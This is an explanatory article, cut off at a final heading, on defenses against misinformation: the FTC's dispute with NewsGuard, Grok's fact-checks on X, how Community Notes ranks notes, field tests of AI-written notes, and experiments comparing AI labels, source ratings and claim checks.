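A low rating can lose a publisher advertising revenue as well as readers, because advertisers use ratings to decide where their ads appear. This has led to a dispute between NewsGuard and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, wrote on X that NewsGuard had helped lead "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. On May 20, 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018, including records of its methods, ratings, customers and communications.

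Ferguson defended the demand in the FTC's March 2026 *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to use lists such as NewsGuard's to withhold advertising from certain publishers. Such an agreement between competitors could violate antitrust law. Ferguson argued that the FTC had not singled NewsGuard out, because 16 other demands in the same investigation were still outstanding, including some to advertising agencies and trade associations. He added that FTC staff had narrowed the demand and that NewsGuard did not claim the demand had changed anything it published.

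NewsGuard considers the FTC's investigation retaliation for journalism that the First Amendment protects. It says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticized or sued it over low ratings. By January 2026, it had given the FTC more than 41,000 pages of documents, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard said its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from services for advertisers.

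NewsGuard also objects to a condition that the FTC attached to the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition bars the merged company from agreements that steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, the FTC defined these viewpoints to include views on the "veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", both of which NewsGuard rates. The FTC replies that the condition doesn't name NewsGuard, applies to every organization of its kind and is meant to prevent collusion in a more concentrated industry.

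On February 6, 2026, NewsGuard sued the FTC in federal court in Washington, claiming violations of the First and Fourth Amendments. The FTC withdrew its demand for records on April 16, saying it no longer needed them because it had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars the companies from using such ratings to direct advertisers' money unless an advertiser explicitly asks for it. NewsGuard responded that this made matters worse because the settlement restricted more of its potential customers.

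In an earlier, similar case, the advocacy group Media Matters sued over an FTC demand for its records, and a district judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation. An appeals court then voted two to one not to suspend that decision while the FTC appealed, the Yale Journal on Regulation reports.

None of these cases will establish whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate or politically fair. An agreement to boycott publishers could be illegal even if the ratings were perfect, and the First Amendment can protect a rating that is wrong. Lower average scores for conservative outlets would not prove bias, because the outlets might differ in accuracy. A better test would be to have fact-checkers judge claims in random articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same score, without knowing who published them. If the ratings are fair, the two groups should have similar error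 rates.

In April, Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the FTC's actions while NewsGuard's suit proceeds, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed and, in May, asked the appeals court to speed up the case, as Perlman (2026) reports in *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*. At a hearing on the appeal, the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

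## What happens when people rely on AI fact-checks?

A patient who sees the neighbor's post about flu shots on X can ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true instead of looking up a website's rating. If she simply accepts the answer, she will be right only when Grok is, so it matters how often Grok is right and whether she can tell when it is wrong.

### What do people ask Grok?

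X users often ask Grok to check claims, though they more often ask it for general information. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months in which users could tag Grok in a reply. About 37% of the requests were for general information, 18% were for verification, 12.5% were for Grok's opinion or support in a debate, and 10% were jokes. Three-quarters of the users tagged Grok only once. Anyone can read Grok's replies, but the median reply had 44 views and no likes, so most probably mattered only to the person who asked.

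Wack and Warren looked only at requests to check something. Their 47,899 requests are a 10% sample, so Grok received roughly 480,000 such requests in January and February 2026. Few were about whether an image or video was authentic, but the sample probably understates how common those requests are, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this". A user who wonders about a picture may instead write "is this AI?"

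Grok rated 19,042 of the posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those ratings were "true". Across all posts with an answer, it rated 40% true, 38% false and 20% mixed, and gave no verdict on the remaining 2%. If these verdicts are roughly right, people who questioned a post on X were about as likely to be doubting something true as something false.

Wack and Warren tested this by having a search-based model from Perplexity check 600 of the requests. When it reached a verdict, it matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts instead of Grok's would lower the share of true posts only from 51.4% to 50.2%, because the disagreements nearly cancel out. Both models could still be making the same mistakes. Some users also tag Grok to mock a post they don't believe, but leaving out requests that looked insincere raised the share only to 53.2%.

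### Why do fact-checks so rarely say "true"?

A patient who doubts the pharmacist's accurate post needs someone to confirm it, but professional fact-checkers seldom rate claims as true. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts in a database covering 39 fact-checking organizations were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look wrong, so the low share doesn't mean that they misjudge true ones. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, rated 74% of its claims true.

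Community Notes can't display notes that confirm a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were not misleading, 27% of all the notes on those posts, and X showed none of them. Wack and Warren traced this to the program's public code, which skips confirming notes when selecting notes to display. X stopped ratings of such notes in March 2022 because users often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed the ratings and says it plans to display confirming notes eventually. On the posts in the sample, raters called confirming notes helpful more often than critical ones (60.6% against 50.0% of ratings), so users may now want them.

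Most false posts don't get a visible note either. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% had a visible one. Visible notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Some of the notes on "true" posts were probably justified, since 37% of them added context or objected to the framing without disputing the central claim. The neighbor's claim that most of the flu patients in the hospital were vaccinated would deserve a note like that.

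Grok is also much faster. Its median response time in this sample was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Until a note appears, Grok's verdict may be the only one available.

### How often is Grok right?

Renault, Mosleh and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts and compared their verdicts with those of Grok-3, a 2025 model. Wack and Warren report that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of Renault and Mosleh's paper, used 100 posts and found a larger gap, 54.5% against 64.0%.

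Grok therefore disagreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would. This doesn't show that its verdicts are as good as a published fact-check. When professionals agree on only six posts in ten, one person's verdict is a weak standard, and a checker that made different or more serious mistakes could match it just as often. Published fact-checks usually go through several people, unlike Grok's answers. The posts were probably also harder to judge than the well-known rumors on which professional fact-checks almost always agree.

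People who ask two chatbots about the same claim sometimes get opposite answers. *@Grok Is This True?* found that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and one said "true" while the other said "false" 13.6% of the time. It also found that versions of Grok available to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok that replies on X. The British charity Full Fact, which has tested several chatbots on false claims, points out that outsiders can't tell which version of a chatbot people are using. A test of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the answers that users see.

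Breaking news is especially difficult for AI to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the start of the war in June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. Al-Monitor (2025) gives examples. Grok said at different times that an AI-generated airport was in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it said that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real. Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false claim that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran.

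These are selected failures by models now well over a year old, but the problem has not disappeared. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok still sometimes missed manipulated material during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. In other cases it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers such as the Iranian site Factnameh. Grok can only cite a fact-check after someone has published it, and the rumor may already have spread by then.

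Readers often can't tell what Grok's verdict is based on. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of its answers linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. If the patient reads in Grok's answer that "reports confirm" the neighbor's claim, she can't tell which reports to check.

### How does Community Notes decide which notes to show?

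A Community Note appears under a post on X only after other contributors have rated the note. They can rate it "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", which the software counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. X uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes that people with different views find helpful. A simple average of the ratings would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe how the algorithm breaks each rating into parts. *Understanding Birdwatch*, an explainer that uses the program's original name, gives the formula:

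predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall baseline and i(u) is how generous rater u usually is. f(u) is the rater's viewpoint and f(n) is the viewpoint the note appeals to, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness score, which measures how much people like the note beyond what their viewpoints and general generosity would explain. X displays the note if this score is high enough.

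The algorithm receives no information about the raters' politics. It chooses values for all these terms that fit the existing ratings as closely as possible, so people who have often agreed in the past get similar viewpoint values. In practice, raters with negative values lean left and those with positive values lean right.

In this invented example, 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. The baseline μ is 0.40, and no rater is unusually generous or strict.

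| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Simple average of all 100 ratings | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint, f(n) | 0 | −0.50 |
| Helpfulness score, i(n) | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Note B would win a vote, but all its support comes from one side. The algorithm attributes most of its popularity to viewpoint, so it gives Note B the lower score.

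Notes are scored on agreement across political lines rather than on accuracy, so a false note that appeals to both sides could get a high score, and an accurate note that one side dislikes could stay hidden. Still, a 2024 study of displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines, conducted before X admitted AI writers, found that 97% were entirely accurate.

### A field test of AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI systems write notes on posts, which human contributors then rate. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these systems and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, wrote one and filtered out weak drafts. The researchers compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

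X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. This gap may not mean the AI notes were worse, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. Where a post had both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes.

The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls each note's score toward zero until there is enough evidence to outweigh this pull. If the other terms in the formula stay fixed, the score is roughly

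i(n) = average excess × N / (N + λ)

where N is the number of ratings, the average excess is how far they lie above what the other terms predict, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose λ is 10 and two equally good notes both have an average excess of 0.5. A note with 51 ratings would score 0.42 and one with 22 would score 0.34. If the threshold for display were 0.40, X would show only the one with more ratings.

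Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 points higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters, but the coefficients of their model imply an advantage of only about 0.01 points among right-leaning raters.

The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes again did better, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. Slightly more of them would have qualified for display (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance.

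The AI notes did well even though X tells raters that AI wrote them. An AI label therefore doesn't prevent people from valuing a text, though the test can't show whether the notes would have scored higher without the label. The AI had its largest advantages on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where there are often authoritative sources to cite. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because a search is less useful for finding out how someone made a picture.

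Li and Bakker measured how helpful people found the notes and did not have experts check their accuracy. Raters said the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources, but a note can do both and still be wrong.

### Why do other comparisons favor AI notes more?

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted all the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that X had displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. This seems to contradict Li and Bakker on how often X displays AI notes, probably because the two studies looked at different posts. R Street counted human notes on all posts, even obscure ones where few people rate notes. Li and Bakker looked only at human notes on posts that many users had flagged, and X displayed twice the share of those.

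R Street also found that AI writers often correct posts that don't need it. About half of the raters who called an AI note unhelpful said it wasn't needed, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note accurately explained where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke. X's software for AI writers adds to this problem because it only lets them submit notes that call a post misleading, so an AI writer couldn't submit a note confirming that the pharmacist's post was correct.

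AI note writers also depend on work by people. According to R Street, their notes frequently cite news organizations and fact-checkers such as Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. If those organizations published less, the AI note writers would have less to cite.

In February 2026, X introduced joint notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions made these notes more helpful, but X displayed only 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. This is probably partly because joint notes got less attention. The median joint note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Most joint notes were on posts that had no other note, so they may also have covered harder cases.

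### Who writes the notes now?

AI now writes more than half of the Community Notes that X displays. Most of the figures here come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. They report that the number of new notes displayed per day rose by 86% between early September 2025, when the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

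An independent count by the news site Indicator produced a similar result. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, compared with about 11% for all AI contributors in December 2025.

Miller and colleagues say AI notes add to what people write, but their figures suggest AI has also replaced some human notes. For every 100 notes X displayed a day before AI writers joined, it now displays 186. If the company's AI writer still produces 52% of them, at most 89 come from people, about a tenth fewer than before. R Street found that people wrote about as many notes as usual until March 2026, so the decline may be more recent, or raters may be giving AI notes some of the attention they used to give human notes.

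Grok's replies may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from before Grok launched on X to estimate what participation would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than they had estimated. Their estimate assumes that earlier trends would have continued without Grok, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the drop.

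The company's AI writer uses Grok models, including one the company trained on past ratings to write notes that contributors will find helpful. Another model uses a note's first few ratings to judge whether it is likely to fail, and deletes it if so. This saves volunteers' time, but the system favors notes that win approval. Miller and colleagues report on ratings, speed and views, but don't test whether the notes are accurate.

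A Grok verdict and a Community Note may now both come from versions of the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. A reader who sees the two agree may still take this as confirmation from a second source. The human raters of Community Notes provide a separate check only if they look at the evidence and don't just approve a note that sounds convincing.

### Do AI verdicts make readers better judges?

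The best-known experiment on this question had a discouraging result, but it used a weak model. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each headline, and others saw fact-checks by people. About half of the participants said whether they believed the headlines, and the rest said whether they would share them.

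ChatGPT rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But of the 20 true headlines, it rated three as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain. The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's assessments lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

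When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people expected a fact-checker to reject anything false. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by almost 16 points. ChatGPT confirmed too few true headlines to help much in this way, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore a fact-check because it comes from AI.

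*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used a much better system, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed each one with the chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot correctly labeled 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the study, the version of the chatbot and whether the headlines were true. The table shows the average change in trust.

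| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

These changes are large compared with the effects of AI labels in earlier experiments, which mostly moved ratings by 2% to 5% of the scale. A verdict of "true" on a true headline moved trust by about 25%. The experiments measured different things, but readers clearly respond far more to an AI's verdict on a claim than to a label marking it as AI-written.

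The table also shows that a wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust by as much as a right one increased it, so the overall effect depends heavily on accuracy. Based on the first study's averages, and ignoring inconclusive answers, a chatbot that judges 90% of true headlines correctly would raise trust in them by an average of 0.74 points. At 60%, the increase would be only 0.17 points, and below about 51%, trust would fall. ChatGPT 3.5 was below that level, with three right verdicts and four wrong ones. Wrong verdicts swayed people somewhat less when the headline was false, perhaps because they already doubted some of those headlines.

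The results from He and colleagues may be too optimistic about everyday use. They told the chatbot to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and they had taken the false headlines from such sites, so it could often look up the answer. Participants also had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, whereas a user on X can ignore Grok. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may have come from being asked again.

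### Does it matter whose chatbot it is?

In studies by He and colleagues, a chatbot's political slant made little difference to how much its fact-checks changed people's minds, even though participants generally noticed it. The researchers made one version of their chatbot lean left and another lean right, and limited each mostly to news outlets on its own side. The main exception was in the first study, where a correct "true" verdict on a politically unwelcome headline raised trust less if it came from a chatbot with views far from the participant's own.

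When participants in the second study could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot labeled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. People who choose a chatbot for its politics can therefore get more wrong verdicts, which they will probably believe.

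A chatbot's reputation may matter more than its slant in how people react to its fact-checks. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment in which AI fact-checks made the beliefs of 1,592 Americans more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants learned that a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Requests to Grok also come disproportionately from Republicans and requests to Perplexity from Democrats, so people in the two parties may increasingly hear from different fact-checkers.

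### What does a "true" verdict add?

Fact-checks that confirm true claims seem to work when people see them. In He and colleagues' studies, a correct verdict of "true" raised trust slightly more than a correct verdict of "false" lowered it. Wack and Warren cite other experiments in which confirming accurate information strengthened belief in it. They also cite an experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with a fact-check framed as a confirmation than with one framed as a refutation. For a patient who doubts the pharmacist's post, a sourced note confirming that antibiotics don't work against the flu could be more useful than warnings about other posts.

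Confirmation is riskier when a claim is true but misleading. If the patient asks whether most of the hospital's flu patients were vaccinated, "true" is the correct answer, and it may persuade her that the shot doesn't work. Wack and Warren recommend testing whether showing readers a confirmation increases their confidence in true but misleading posts. Until someone does, a system that confirms such a claim should also give the comparison with unvaccinated people.

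## Which defense catches which errors?

Take again the invented feed of 1,000 posts, 100 of them false, on which AI wrote 60 of the false posts and 360 of the true ones. Three defenses each put a warning on some of the posts, under these assumptions:

- A perfect AI label appears on all 420 AI-written posts and on nothing else.
- Half of the false posts and 5% of the true ones link to sites with poor reliability ratings, so a source warning appears on 50 false posts and 45 true ones.
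- A claim checker reaches half of the posts, chosen at random. That gives it 50 false posts, of which it flags 90%, and 450 true posts, of which it wrongly flags 4%. It confirms the rest.

The table assumes a reader who disbelieves every post with a warning and believes all the others. Real readers react much less strongly, especially to AI labels, so the table shows how much a reader could learn from each warning, not how people would behave.

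| | No defense | AI label | Source rating | Claim checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts marked | 0 | 420 | 95 | 63 |
| False posts marked | 0 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| True posts marked | 0 | 360 | 45 | 18 |
| False posts missed | 100 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Chance that a marked post is false | – | 14% | 53% | 71% |
| Reader's total errors | 100 | 400 | 95 | 73 |

The AI label catches the most false posts but leaves the reader with the most errors, because she also rejects 360 true posts. She would make fewer errors if she ignored the label. The source rating is barely better than believing everything. The claim checker catches the fewest false posts but leaves the reader with the fewest errors. A study that tested only false posts would rank the three defenses in the opposite order.

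The claim checker also confirms 432 true posts, perhaps including the pharmacist's. It confirms five false ones by mistake, so about 1% of confirmed posts are false, compared with 10% of the posts it didn't check. A missing AI label is much weaker evidence that a post is true, since 7% of unlabeled posts are false.

### What would reverse the ranking?

The claim checker's lead depends on the share of posts it reaches. If that share is k, it prevents 90k errors by catching false posts and causes 36k by flagging true ones, so the reader makes 100 − 54k errors in total. Below about 9%, it does worse than the source rating. Community Notes falls short of that. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a visible note, although those posts drew 5.3% of the likes.

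False alarms matter even more. If the checker wrongly flagged 9% of the true posts it reached instead of 4%, it would no longer outperform the source rating, and above 10% the reader would do better without it. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with headlines, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled a fifth of the true ones false. At that rate, the reader would make 145 errors. If she also treated its many "unsure" verdicts as warnings, she would make more than 430, which is worse than with the AI label. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, flagged 34% of PolitiFact's true claims in the test described earlier, which would give about 208 errors, though ordinary true posts are probably easier to recognize.

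The AI label would lead to the fewest errors if AI use were concentrated in false posts. If AI wrote 90% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones, a reader relying on the label would make 55 errors. The likelihood ratio would be 18, compared with 1.5 on the illustrative feed. The source rating would lead to the fewest errors if fewer than 23 true posts linked to poorly rated sites.

How the methods rank also depends on the share of false posts. With 500 true and 500 false posts, the reader would make 500 errors by believing everything, 400 with the AI label, 285 with the claim checker and 275 with the source rating.

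Finally, the count weights both errors equally, although believing a false claim about a medicine may be much worse than doubting a true one. If it is more than 5.4 times as bad, the source rating works better than the claim checker. If it is more than about 17 times as bad, rejecting every post works best, and at no weighting is the AI label the best option.

### Speed, cost and power

The table adds practical differences that the count of errors leaves out. It separates fact-checks by people from those by AI.

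| | AI label | Source rating | Human fact-check | AI fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to | Whether the text is true | Differences between articles on the same site | Claims without public evidence; often also omissions | The same, and evidence the model can't find |
| Speed | Immediate if the writing tool marks its output | Immediate, except for new sites | Hours or longer | About a minute |
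| Coverage | AI content that someone discloses or software recognizes | Posts that link to a rated site | A small share of posts | Potentially any post that someone asks about |
| Cost | Low per post | High per site, low per article | High per claim | Low per claim |
| How deceivers get around it | Hide the AI use, strip the marks or write by hand | Start a new site or post without a link | Mislead with true statements | Mislead with true statements or plant false pages for the model to find |
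| Who decides | Lawmakers, toolmakers, platforms and uploaders | The rating company and the businesses that use its scores | Editors, or volunteers and a platform's algorithm | The company that runs the model |

The defenses differ most in how much a liar must do to evade them. They can avoid a self-disclosed AI label by not disclosing that they used AI, and a bad source rating by moving to a new web address. To get past a competent fact-checker, the neighbor would have to change the claim itself, for example from "the shot gives you the flu" to the true but misleading statement about hospital admissions.

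Honest writers can lose trust by disclosing that they used AI. LeeYouk describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed using AI to extend magazine images. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would see a label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

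AI fact-checks are faster and cover more posts than Community Notes. Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post with a visible note. But the company that provides the answers also decides who gets them. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which it did not do when Wack and Warren collected their data. Volunteers share the work of Community Notes, but X still decides which kinds of notes can appear. It does not show notes that confirm a post, so readers see few "true" verdicts.

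### Do defenses make people doubt everything?

Warnings about falsehood can add to a doubt that many readers already have. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found a modest lean toward doubt. People misjudged true news more than false news by 0.32 standard deviations, while they rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. In the studies with data on individuals, about 59% of participants leaned toward doubt and 35% toward belief.

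This lean toward doubt depends on which news researchers choose. Most researchers took their false items from fact-checking sites. In three papers, with 10,170 American participants, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they were published. Participants rated them soon afterwards, as did fact-checkers or researchers. These participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned toward belief. People may therefore be too skeptical of news in general but too trusting of new claims that nobody has checked.

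Participants also leaned clearly toward doubting news that went against their politics (0.58), but showed no significant lean on news that suited them. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. A general warning would add to people's doubt about unwelcome news, which they already doubt too much.

Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. They presented each of these as two posts in a mock Facebook feed, and tested both a standard version and one designed to cause less distrust. In the United States, fact-checks that emphasized who had made a false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points on the rating scale and belief in true claims by 0.11.

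Fact-checks lowered belief about three times as much for each false post as for each true one, and they were the only intervention that improved discernment in the United States. But if belief in every post on the 1,000-post feed fell by these amounts, the total drop would be 95 points for the 900 true posts and 35 for the 100 false ones. The totals would balance only if belief fell nine times as much for each false post as for each true one. AI labels are further from that ratio, since in most experiments they lowered belief in true and false statements about equally.

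The results varied by country. In Poland, no intervention improved discernment, and the standard kind of news coverage made it worse. In Hong Kong, no intervention had a significant effect on belief. The redesigned versions did no better overall, perhaps because the changes were subtle; more than a third of participants failed a question testing whether they had noticed them. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up survey, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared a week later. One exposure evidently doesn't make people permanently distrustful, but the experiment can't show what happens to people who see warnings every day.

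### Direct comparisons

Several trials have compared warnings about a text's source with corrections of its claims. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, 292 people read invented news articles, one of which said that a blood pressure drug also treated the symptoms of menopause. In some versions, a gynecologist corrected the claim. In others, she revealed that the researcher behind it had undisclosed funding from the drug's maker. Participants then answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

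People who never saw a false claim scored 4.11 on average, and those who saw it unchallenged scored 6.87. Discrediting the source lowered the average to 5.17, correcting the claim lowered it to 4.62, and doing both lowered it to 4.17. Correcting the claim therefore removed about 82% of its influence, discrediting the source removed about 62%, and doing both removed almost all of it.

A second experiment, with 564 people, included a warning much like a poor source rating. It said that a media outlet had a history of false and misleading claims, and it removed about 58% of a false claim's influence. NewsGuard's icons had no detectable average effect on belief, but they were small symbols next to links, while these readers saw a specific accusation right after the false claim. The warning also lowered belief in new claims from the same outlet, from 5.89 to 4.63 out of 10. That is useful against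 an outlet that keeps publishing falsehoods, but readers had no way of knowing whether the new claims were true.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AI as the source. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The one-sided article was equally persuasive, within the margin of error, whether the byline named ChatGPT or a fictional Alex Kennedy. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, had no significant effect. A longer warning before the article, explaining how AI can be biased or invent facts, lowered people's trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

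The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article with invented experts and statistics and gave some readers a 77-word correction. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence and the warning about AI did not, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Only readers who got both the warning and the correction answered in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Similarly, a patient who distrusts chatbots wouldn't know what was wrong with a false post about the flu shot until someone told her that the shot contains no live virus.

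Other trials compare different pairs of defenses. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, on misleading images, a "False" label reduced people's willingness to share a post, but an "AI-Generated" label did not. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's accuracy verdicts influenced readers more than the name of the news organization. This supports the earlier finding that readers follow AI verdicts, right or wrong. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims as much as expert ones. If that holds for other topics, platforms with too few professional fact-checkers could use volunteers and persuade readers just as well.

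None of these trials tested an AI label, a source rating and a claim check on the same mix of true and false posts. The experiments on discrediting sources challenged only false claims, so they show which method weakens belief in a falsehood but not which one helps readers tell true claims from false ones.

### Dividing the work

The defenses fail in different ways, so a platform could use each where it is strongest. Provenance suits images offered as proof, because whether such an image is evidence depends on its origin. LeeYouk points out that journalists' codes of ethics already make a similar distinction by requiring clear labels on illustrations and reenactments. A platform following this rule would require a prominent label on an AI-generated picture of a crowded hospital if the neighbor presented it as a photograph of last winter's flu ward, but not if the pharmacist used it to decorate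 her post.

Serious objections remain even in this case. A screenshot can separate a picture from its record, and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that an AI label can lower belief in a true caption. Dishonest people also gain a "liar's dividend" when the public knows that AI can fake evidence, because they can dismiss real recordings as AI. If readers came to expect a signed record with all evidence, an authentic video from a witness without the right equipment would be easier to dismiss.

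Claim checks are the natural choice for factual statements, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The main objection is that checkers can't reach everything, but source ratings and AI labels could help them decide where to start. Suppose the checker on the 1,000-post feed still handles 500 posts but begins with the 95 from poorly rated sites and picks the rest at random. It would reach about 72 false posts instead of 50, and the reader's errors would fall from 73 to about 52. Starting with the 420 AI-written posts instead would reduce the errors to about 58. A perfect AI label can therefore help a checker choose posts, even though it misleads a reader who treats it as a verdict on whether a post is true.

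Labels that depend on writers' honesty could make fact-checking less effective. In the earlier scenario, honest writers labeled half of their AI-written posts, and writers of false posts labeled only a tenth of theirs. A checker that began with labeled posts would reach fewer false posts than one that chose at random, and the reader would make about 80 errors.

If checkers choose what to check by source and look mainly at poorly rated sites, they will find most of their errors there. This may seem to justify the ratings while mistakes by respected outlets go unnoticed. Checkers could reduce this risk by spending part of their time on randomly chosen posts, which would also show them how accurate the ratings are.

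Another option is to check the claims that could do the most harm first, but AI origin is a poor guide to which those are. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation and judged that 46 could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, while the other 66 had little or no such potential. A checker who ranked posts by possible harm would probably put the neighbor's claims about vaccines near the top, although no AI was involved. But someone has to estimate the harm before anyone knows whether the claim is true, which gives whoever sets the priorities considerable influence over which claims people hear challenged.

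## What should AI systems show people so they can judge an answer?

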